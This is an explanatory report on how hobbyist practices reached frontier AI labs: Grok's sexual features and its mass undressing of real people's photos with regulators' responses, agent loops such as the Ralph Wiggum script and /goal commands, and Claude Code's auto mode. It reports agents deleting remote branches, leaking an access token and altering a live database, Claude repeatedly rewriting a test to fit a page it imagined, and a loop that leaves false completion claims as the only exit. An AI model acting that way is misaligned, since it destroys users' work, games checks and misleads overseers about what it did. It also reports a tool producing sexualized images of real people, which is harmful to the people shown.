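Elon Musk's xAI was the first frontier lab to make sexual content a selling point. It had already advertised Grok as a chatbot that answers questions others refuse. In July 2025 xAI introduced companions, animated characters that talk with paying users. One of them, Ani, is an anime-style young woman who flirts and, as a user spends more time with her, appears in lingerie. In August xAI added Grok Imagine, which generates images and short videos and had a "spicy" setting for sexual material. A reporter for The Verge tried the setting and got a video of Taylor Swift topless without asking for nudity.

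xAI did not credit any hobbyist project for these features. Its recruiters did advertise for an engineer to work on "waifus", a fan term for fictional women whom people treat as romantic partners, so the company knew the culture it was selling to. That culture is much older than language models, and Replika had shown by then that people would pay for a romantic chatbot. The evidence supports a shared audience better than it supports copying.

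Black Forest Labs, a German open-weight developer whose founders had helped create Stable Diffusion, provides a firmer link. Its Flux model became Grok's first image generator in August 2024. xAI replaced Flux with its own model that December, months before introducing the "spicy" setting. The people who had made the hobbyists' favourite model were therefore also supplying a frontier lab, but this is not evidence of where xAI got the idea of sexual content. xAI absorbed and normalized the practice by selling as a feature what other labs treated as a breach of their rules.

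### OpenAI's adult mode

In August 2025, Altman gave the absence of a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of OpenAI putting users ahead of growth. On 14 October, he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. When critics objected, he defended the decision and compared it to age ratings for films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

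This proposal was much narrower than xAI's. TechSpot reports that Altman promised written erotica and said the mode would not turn ChatGPT into a generator of pornography. The proposal did not contradict OpenAI's position in 2021, because the dispute with Latitude had been about children. But the plan depended on telling adults from minors. Fortune (2025) reports that the entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted it could "backfire hard" because parents would not trust the age checks.

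OpenAI missed its December date and then a second one in early 2026. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to objections from all three groups. According to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. The objections concerned unhealthy attachment to chatbots and minors' exposure to sexual content, according to the Financial Times story as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

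OpenAI confirmed the hold but gave milder reasons. TechSpot reports that the company was refocusing on other products, the same reason it gave for closing its video app Sora that week. *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wanted research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding. These reasons are compatible with the Financial Times account, since a company short of staff and computing power is more likely to drop a product that its investors dislike. Thurrott suggests that OpenAI also wanted to avoid a scandal like Grok's, which is plausible given the dates, but OpenAI has not said so.

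According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained. OpenAI had become stricter with younger users. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a version for anyone the company detects to be under 18, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings. OpenAI had planned to allow the hobbyists' practice with limits on age and format, but for now it excludes the practice.

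### Grok and photographs of real people

In late December 2025, X, the social network that xAI owns, let users edit any picture on the site by asking Grok, without the consent of the person who had posted it. Users began telling Grok to undress the people in ordinary photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok's account published the results in public replies. The targets included private women, celebrities, politicians and children. Some of the pictures showed children as victims of physical harm, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

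"Nudify" sites had let users make sexualized images of real people for years, but users had to seek them out. According to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, building Grok into X gave many more people this ability. X also distributed the images, often where the victim and her acquaintances would see them.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour posted by Grok's account over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images posted by Grok in the nine days to 8 January. It had AI models classify 525,000 of them, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

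The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the highest figures. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted in 11 days, and used an AI tool to sort them. About 65% were sexualized, which implies a total of roughly 3 million. Its staff checked the images that seemed to show children and estimated a total of about 23,000.

| Estimate | Period | Sexualized images | Average per day |
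|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 5–6 January | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |
| New York Times | 31 December–8 January | 1.8 million, women only | 200,000 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 3 million | 273,000 |

The estimates are fairly close, considering that they use different definitions of a sexualized image. The Center included photorealistic images of people in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the original pictures or the requests, so its total contains an unknown number of images of consenting or invented adults. None of the counts include anything people made privately in Grok's separate app.

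Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure was an estimate of sexualized images that appeared to show children, a wider category than the legal one. It was based on only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could have moved it by about a fifth in either direction. Even the low end would be about 19,000 images in 11 days.

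#### What X and xAI changed

X at first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January it let only paying subscribers request images from Grok's account on X, which reduced the volume but made the ability a paid feature. Five days later it said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block such images in Grok's own app where they were illegal.

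The changes were incomplete. In mid and late January, Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, and it often produced sexualized versions even when told that the subject had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that still found explicit images on xAI's platform.

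Vergnolle attributes the failure to the company's choices. She cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's users at more than 80 million a month during that period. X had also published three annual risk reports, required by EU law, that did not assess Grok. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

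#### How governments responded

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, followed by Malaysia a day later and the Philippines soon after. All three restored access within about three weeks, after assurances from the company. These blocks were the quickest penalties to be imposed and the shortest. India's government ordered X to review Grok and remove unlawful content, and California's attorney general told xAI to stop producing it.

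Paris prosecutors added the images to an existing investigation of X and searched its offices on 3 February. Le Monde reported in March that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise the company's value. The UK and Irish data-protection regulators also opened cases.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026 (Ofcom, 2026). The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for what Grok posted there, but Digital Policy Alert reports that on 3 February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. In February and March, Ofcom audited X and Grok using its own accounts.

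In October Ofcom dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, for now and without making a finding. It had discovered that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted material. X had fixed the fault, which was unrelated to Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the rest of the case, on illegal content, remains open. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding by then. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

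The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission had still not reached a decision on 3 December, when Vergnolle warned that American officials were pressing Europe to enforce the law less. Neither of these regulators had penalized X for the images eleven months after they appeared.

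### Laws before and after Grok

Some lawmakers acted against sexual deepfakes while they were still a hobbyist practice, although the slow pace of these cases seems to support the common complaint that regulators ignored the practice until it reached a mainstream platform. The practice began in 2017, when a Reddit user shared face-swapped pornography and others released free software for making it. In 2019, three years before Stable Diffusion was released, Virginia made it a crime to share such images maliciously. South Korea passed a similar law in 2020.

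Prosecutors also pursued individuals who used hobbyist tools. In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children. That August San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" sites, which had received 200 million visits in six months. Australia's eSafety had forced three such services out of the country before the Grok episode. Regulators had also acted on companion chatbots more than two years before xAI introduced Ani. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to minors.

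| Rule | Adopted | In effect | Who it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's deepfake provision | 2019 | July 2019 | People who share images |
| UK offence of sharing intimate deepfakes | October 2023 | January 2024 | People who share images |
| US Take It Down Act | May 2025 | May 2025 and May 2026 | People who publish images; platforms |
| UK offence of creating intimate deepfakes | June 2025 | February 2026 | People who make or request images |
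| California's companion-chatbot law | October 2025 | January 2026 | Chatbot operators |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Mid-2026 | 2 December 2026 | Providers and users of AI systems |

The US Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Its sponsors introduced it in 2024 after cases such as one in Texas, where a schoolgirl's classmate used AI to make nude images from her photographs and shared them on Snapchat. Publishing such images was already a crime when users began undressing people in images with Grok. However, platforms did not have to remove reported images within 48 hours until 19 May 2026, so X faced no federal removal deadline at the time.

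California's governor signed the companion-chatbot law on 13 October 2025, the day before Altman announced his plan for erotica. The law was mainly a response to a series of teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots, first on Character.AI and later on ChatGPT. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also regularly remind the user that the chatbot is not human and take measures against sexually explicit images. The law still allows adults to engage in sexual role-play, so it would not have prohibited Ani or OpenAI's proposed mode.

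The Grok episode had a clearer effect on how quickly governments acted and how far they held toolmakers responsible, as well as the people who share images. British ministers had announced a ban on nudification tools on 18 December 2025, days before the episode began. In January they said they would add the ban to a crime bill already before Parliament. They also brought into force the offence of creating such images, which Parliament had passed the previous June. In September Ofcom warned platforms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

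The complaint has more substance in the EU. A 2024 directive already required member states to criminalize the sharing of sexual deepfakes, but gave them until June 2027. The ban on the tools came faster. Members of the European Parliament proposed it in March 2026, two months after the Grok episode, as an addition to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act. Their version, described in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, exempted systems with effective safeguards. Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July with a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

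The EU ban covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports this wording and a separate clause on child sexual abuse material. Fiction about invented adults therefore remains legal. A provider breaks the law by selling a system made for banned images, or by selling a general one without reasonable measures to prevent them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Such measures can include abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The second rule could apply to a product like Grok, whose developer can add safeguards centrally, but it is harder to apply to an open-weight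 image model because users can remove its safeguards.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide company turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. Small sites with obscure owners may be harder to reach than X. On the afternoon the ban began, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online, according to research reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. One afternoon is too soon to judge enforcement. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU.

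## Autonomous agent loops, 2023 to 2026

Hobbyists made agent loops famous in spring 2023, but the early loops rarely finished a task and the excitement soon faded. By mid-2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had built loops into their coding agents. Anthropic named one of its versions after an independent programmer's technique, so the practice almost certainly reached the company from outside. Models also improved greatly over those three years, so it is unclear how much the programmer's idea mattered.

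### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published AutoGPT on GitHub at the end of March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. That same week, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who wrote software in his spare time, described a similar program that became BabyAGI. AutoGPT received more than 100,000 stars within about a month. Both programs ran on OpenAI's closed models, so agent loops, unlike uncensored models, never depended on open weights.

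Suppose a user wanted AutoGPT to compare the prices of paper cups from three suppliers. It worked roughly like this:

1. The user typed the goal, and the program included it in every request to the model.
2. The model wrote a short plan, such as finding suppliers and then visiting their sites.
3. The model chose one action from a fixed list, such as a web search, and the program carried it out.
4. The program added the result to the text that the model would see next.
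5. It also saved a record of the step outside the model, since the full history would soon outgrow the context window.
6. The model received the goal, the latest steps and any saved records that looked relevant, and chose its next action. The loop ended when the model chose the action that meant "finished".

BabyAGI kept a to-do list. One request to the model carried out the top task, another wrote new tasks based on the result, and a third put the list in order. If each finished task produced more than one new task on average, the list kept growing.

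Users often saw AutoGPT repeat the same search or drift into research they hadn't asked for. This was partly because errors compound over many steps, as Gwern had calculated for step-by-step prompting. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake only about 8% of the time. An agent can recover from mistakes it detects, but AutoGPT had little means of detecting them because the same model did the work and judged it.

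Limited memory made this worse. The standard GPT-4 could take in 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. The program fetched older records by their similarity to the current step, and if it missed the record of a failed search, nothing in the model's input showed that the search had already been tried. Wandering was also expensive. OpenAI charged 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens, so a step that filled the context window cost about 25 cents for input alone.

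### Loops before AutoGPT

Researchers had published the core of this loop the previous autumn. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google had a model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action such as looking something up in Wikipedia, and reading the result. On a set of simulated household tasks, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of a system trained by imitation, although the ReAct model had seen only one or two worked examples. The model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action, a problem that would later frustrate AutoGPT's users. On one set of questions, Yao and colleagues stopped it after seven steps because they had found that more steps didn't help.

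Before GPT-4's public release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could act independently. The testers put it in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. OpenAI described the test in its GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, about two weeks before AutoGPT appeared.

Hobbyists may have got the idea from the research. Nakajima's first description of his program mentions LangChain, a software library that already offered agents modelled on ReAct. People at the labs also noticed the hobbyist projects. Lilian Weng, then at OpenAI, called AutoGPT and BabyAGI "inspiring examples" in a June 2023 essay on agents, which also covered ReAct. But OpenAI hired Yao in 2024, so it could have learned the loop from him rather than from AutoGPT. The hobbyists' main contribution was probably to show that many people wanted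 autonomous agents and that the early ones worked badly.

### The Ralph Wiggum loop

Modern coding agents contain a loop much like ReAct's. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the company's Codex agent calls the model, performs the actions the model chooses, such as reading or editing files, and continues until the task is complete or the user cancels. In 2025 Geoffrey Huntley, an Australian software developer, put a second loop around the first by writing a script that restarted a coding agent with the same instructions whenever it stopped. He named the method after Ralph Wiggum, a dim but cheerful child in *The Simpsons*.

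Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, recalls seeing Huntley present the idea to about 15 programmers in June 2025. Dex is Dexter Horthy, who runs the AI engineering company HumanLayer. Huntley published the method in July, and the whole program fitted on one line:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done`

This script sends the contents of PROMPT.md to Amp, a commercial coding agent, waits for Amp to finish, and repeats indefinitely. The published line sends only that file each time, although VentureBeat describes the script as feeding the model's entire output back into the next request. Each session starts with an empty context, but the agent can find its earlier work in the project's files.

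Suppose a billing program fails three of its 40 tests. The agent's instructions, in PROMPT.md, are to read a file of notes, run the tests, fix one failure without editing any test, update the notes and stop.

| Pass | Tests failing at the start | What the agent does | What it adds to the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dates, rounding, refunds | Repairs the reading of dates | Dates work |
| 2 | Rounding, refunds | Repairs rounding but breaks invoice totals | Rounding works; totals now fail |
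| 3 | Refunds, totals | Adds up the items before rounding | Totals work; do not round each item |
| 4 | Refunds | Repairs refunds | All 40 tests pass |

The agent in pass 3 has no memory of pass 2, so it learns about the broken totals from the tests and the notes. AutoGPT had nothing like these tests, which catch a mistake whether or not the model detects it. They also let the agent try again after a failed repair, which raises its overall chance of success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 97% of the time.

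However, attempts are often not independent, and a model that holds the same false belief every time can keep failing no matter how often it tries. In *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, Wojcik (2026) describes Claude writing a test for a web page that looked for an element in the wrong place. Claude kept changing the test to match a page structure it had made up, and each change used another pass.

Huntley's line also has no way to stop. In the billing example, it would begin a fifth pass with nothing left to repair. Dex reports that Huntley used the term "overbaking" for what happens when an agent runs too long and adds bizarre features, such as encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A user can avoid this by having the script quit when all the tests pass, though this requires someone to write the tests.

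Dex's own results were mixed. In August 2025 he let one loop write the specifications for a productivity tool and another build the tool from them. He read neither the specifications nor the code, and the output was poor because the specifications were wrong. He then spent about an hour writing coding standards, half of it with a colleague, and ran a loop for six hours to make an untidy codebase follow them. Colleagues liked the result but never merged it, because it soon conflicted with other people's changes. His team now runs such loops once a night and merges one small change each morning.

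Success stories also circulated. VentureBeat repeats one from the documentation of Anthropic's version, in which a developer completed a $50,000 contract for $297 in model fees. Such stories show that a loop can produce these results, but they don't show how often, because nobody collected the failures in the same way.

### Anthropic's plugin

By December 2025 Anthropic had released an official Ralph plugin for Claude Code, its coding agent. VentureBeat attributes the plugin to Boris Cherny, who led work on Claude Code. *Ralph Loop*, the plugin's page, describes it as "implementing the Ralph Wiggum technique". This explicit credit and the borrowed name make it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the technique independently. The page listed 196,527 installs in 2026, which suggests considerable curiosity but does not show that anyone ran the loop or that it worked.

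Anthropic kept the repeated prompt and the reliance on files, but changed how the loop starts and stops. Its plugin uses a stop hook, a small program that runs whenever Claude tries to end its session. The user chooses a completion phrase, and if Claude has not printed it, the hook blocks the exit and supplies the original prompt again. The user can also limit the number of iterations. In the billing example, a user might tell Claude to print "DONE" once all 40 tests pass and allow at most ten iterations.

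The cap fixes an obvious defect in Huntley's line, which would keep spending money until somebody noticed. It limits how long an agent runs, but an agent can delete the wrong files in a single pass. Dex also found that the plugin tended to fail unless he turned off Claude Code's permission prompts. VentureBeat therefore went too far in concluding that Huntley had proved the loop possible and Anthropic had "proved it could be safe".

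Huntley did not accept the plugin as his method. *Ralph Wiggum (and why Claude Code's implementation isn't it)*, a set of notes on a video he made with Horthy, explains that his script wipes the model's context on every pass, whereas Anthropic's plugin stays in one session. When a long session fills the context window, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a process called compaction, which may drop something the model needs. In an interview for Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley discussed how to avoid compaction and manage "context rot", the decline in a model's work as its context fills up. Horthy shares the objection, saying that the point of Ralph was to cut work into small pieces and give each its own context window, not to run forever.

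Pocock (2026), in *Why the Anthropic Ralph plugin sucks (use a bash loop instead)*, gives an example in which the plugin's context window is about 20% full after one task, 35% after two and 50% after three. Huntley's script would start each of those tasks with an empty window. Pocock thinks models begin to make more mistakes at around 40%, but he doesn't say how he arrived at that threshold and admits that people argue about where it lies.

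Fresh sessions have drawbacks too. Every pass must reread the notes and code, and if the notes leave out a failed repair, the next session may well try it again. Dex and Huntley ran the two versions side by side on 1 January 2026, but when Dex wrote his history five days later, he had not evaluated what either had built. The critics' explanation is plausible, and compaction certainly loses information, but they provide no measurement of how much worse the plugin performs.

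### An exit only for success

The plugin's instructions to the model also drew a complaint. A LessWrong post, *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, quotes a passage telling Claude that even if it believes the task is impossible, it "MUST NOT output a false promise statement", where the "promise" is the completion phrase. The post reports that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked to check Anthropic's plugins for possible model welfare concerns, described the wording as a "weaponization of its commitment to honesty", and that repeated attempts gave the same result.

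That is weak evidence about welfare, because the question invited Claude to find a problem. But the criticism also has a practical side that doesn't depend on whether a model can suffer. If a model can end the loop only by declaring success, an impossible task forces it to either continue uselessly or make a false statement. Suppose that two of the 40 billing tests contradict each other. No repair can satisfy both, so a user who has set no cap would return to either a large bill or a false "DONE". It would be useful to report the conflict, but the plugin's instructions gave Claude no way to end the loop by doing so.

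### Goals in Codex and Claude Code

At the end of April 2026, OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex. The user states an objective, and Codex keeps working until it judges the objective met or uses up a set token budget. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026), the independent programmer Simon Willison called this OpenAI's "own version of the Ralph loop". He traced most of the feature to two prompts that Codex adds at the end of a turn, when the agent would normally hand control back to the user. One is an instruction to continue, and the other deals with the budget.

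OpenAI's guide to the command, *Follow a goal*, does not mention Huntley. However, the company's president, Greg Brockman, linked the command to Ralph in a one-line post of 1 May, which traeai's *codex now has a built in Ralph loop++* (2026) reproduces. The post shows that a senior person at OpenAI knew of the hobbyist loop and regarded the new command as an improved version of it, but it doesn't explain what the company took from Ralph.

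Anthropic gave Claude Code its own /goal on 11 May, according to InventiveHQ. The shared name and the gap of 11 days suggest that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI, although "goal" is an ordinary word and Anthropic may have been working on the feature for some time. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that the command uses a stop hook, like the Ralph plugin, but Claude no longer decides when it has finished. After each turn, a smaller model reads the conversation and classifies the goal as met, not yet met or impossible. If Claude goes several turns without using a tool, the program stops the loop and returns control to the user.

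| Loop | Context | What ends it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntley's script | New session each pass | The user | None |
| Anthropic's Ralph plugin | One session | Claude prints the completion phrase | Optional number of passes |
| OpenAI's /goal | One session, with compaction | Codex judges the goal met | Token budget |
| Anthropic's /goal | One session, with compaction | A separate model judges the goal met or impossible | Optional, written into the goal |

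The separate judge can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what Claude has shown in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to name a check whose output will appear there, such as a test command, and to state what must not change. For the billing program, a good goal would be that all 40 tests pass and no test file has been edited.

The "impossible" verdict is close to what the LessWrong author had wanted. In an update to *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, the author had Claude Fable 5 try the new command in June 2026 and found the language less coercive. Claude reported one remaining gap, that a request to stop had no effect, and suggested adding "or document why it isn't achievable" to any goal that would run unattended. The author had filed the original complaint with Anthropic, but it is unclear whether the company acted on it.

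None of the companies' versions restored the fresh session that Huntley thought essential. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user on OpenAI's forum complained that long sessions kept producing work without getting closer to the result, and that a fresh, narrow task worked better. One user's experience proves little, but Huntley designed his method to prevent this kind of failure.

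The labs added budgets, caps and a separate judge to the hobbyist loop. OpenAI also soon treated it as routine. On 21 May, three weeks after releasing /goal as an experiment, the company made it generally available and advertised runs lasting "hours or days" (gihyo.jp, 2026). The guide now describes it as "a background task you don't need to monitor". In June, OpenAI published a white paper for organisations, *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* (2026). In July 2025, the same practice had been a joke with a serious point. When someone at a San Francisco meetup that October asked Dex whether he recommended it, he said only that people should try everything.

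The hobbyist practice then returned to the open community by way of a frontier lab. Nous Research, the group behind much of YaRN, added a /goal command to its own open-source agent, Hermes. The group's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* calls the feature "our take on the Ralph loop" and credits OpenAI's version, naming the engineer Eric Traut, as the direct inspiration.

### How much better models explain

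Hobbyists and labs may have arrived at loops separately because models improved. METR, which grew out of the team behind the GPT-4 loop test, has the most useful measurements of that improvement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself may finish those tasks much sooner.

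| Model | 50% time horizon | Loops at the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 5 minutes | AutoGPT and BabyAGI |
| Best model, March 2025 | About 1 hour | Huntley starts a few months later |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | Ralph becomes popular |

The Opus figure comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. A year after Opus 4.5 came out, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that progress had continued but was getting harder to measure. Time horizons for individual models are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way but would hardly change the rate of growth. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.5 were only about two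 hours, it would be more than 20 times GPT-4's.

The timing fits as well. Huntley published in July 2025, but Ralph went viral only in the last weeks of the year, just after Opus 4.5 came out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to think 2025 was unusually important. He reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, whereas longer ones become steadily harder. Most of the rise in time horizons from five minutes to an hour was therefore across tasks of similar difficulty, while all of the rise from one hour to nearly five was across increasingly hard ones.

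Two programmers who commented on the LessWrong post had different results with loops. One, using Opus 4.5, gave a loop a target score and came back five hours later to a very good result. The other mostly used the weaker Sonnet 4.5 and had never managed to keep it working on a task for more than 20 minutes, even in a loop. The comparison is rough because their tasks and amounts of practice differed, but looping alone was not enough for the second programmer.

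Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times the figure from OpenAI's published data on its own staff's use of AI, and 41 times the figure from Google's. This gap is a serious problem for forecasting the automation of whole jobs. It matters less for loops, because people mostly use them on work that a program can check, and METR's long tasks are also of this kind. Models did much worse where METR tested judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. OpenAI's advice to give /goal a "verifiable stopping condition" reflects the same limit.

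Better models are therefore the best explanation of why loops became useful, so the labs would likely have built something similar without Huntley. But better models don't explain why Anthropic's first version was named after his joke, or why Brockman described OpenAI's as "Ralph loop++". Huntley probably influenced when the labs offered an outer loop and what the first one looked like, though they left out the part of his design he cared about most, which was starting every pass with an empty context.

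## Agents that act without asking permission, 2025 to 2026

A loop that runs overnight is of little use if it stops every few minutes to ask for approval. For about its first year, Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic described these settings as "purposefully conservative" and conceded that they kept people from starting a large task and walking away.

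Anthropic let users turn off permission prompts with a setting named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The company warned that this could have destructive results, and told people to do it only in isolated environments, where an agent can't reach anything valuable. Programmers call this "YOLO mode", from "you only live once", and OpenAI used the slang for Codex's `--yolo` option (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). The labs, not hobbyists, built the feature, but users made a habit of relying on it, often without the isolation.

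### How many people skipped the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier report. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. It found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. About half of command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

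Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests without reading them, but the rate alone can't show this because most requests are harmless. If three in every 100 requests deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves an even larger share. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, but a programmer may reject a plan just because a different design would be better. The 25% figure is more informative because nobody reviewed individual actions in those sessions.

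Both hobbyists and professionals skipped permission prompts. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that constant requests were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its usual limits. One configuration file gave standing approval to `--yolo`. Both labs cite users' behaviour as a reason for changing their products, but they could have seen it among their own staff without reading forums.

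### Auto mode, from preview to default

On 24 March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for customers on its Team plan, calling it a "middle path" between asking about everything and skipping every check. A separate model reviews potentially harmful actions before they run, looking for any that could destroy something, send private data elsewhere or go beyond what the user asked for. Approved actions run without a prompt. When an action is blocked, Claude has to find a safer way to continue or ask the user. The ordinary prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

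Anthropic could draw on a log of its own agents' mistakes, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three of them. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three mistakes to agents being overeager to help.

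In early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone too far, the check let through 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

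Anthropic said auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all permissions, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully reviewed every action. It said the mode was meant for the first group and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble.

Less than five months later, on 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless a user or administrator had already chosen another setting. The change applied even to people who had been reviewing every action. Large organisations still had to opt in. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans.

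Anthropic's advice also changed as it normalized auto mode, a version of YOLO mode with an added check. In the preview, Anthropic recommended isolated environments even with auto mode on. The August announcement did not repeat this, and recommended human review of Claude's actions only for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### The test with 1,053 testers

The main evidence for the August change is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom Anthropic recruited through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

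| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed were also hard for people to spot.

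Testers paid less attention as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the study's best evidence for approval fatigue because it shows people getting worse at the task and doesn't depend on how many ordinary requests are safe.

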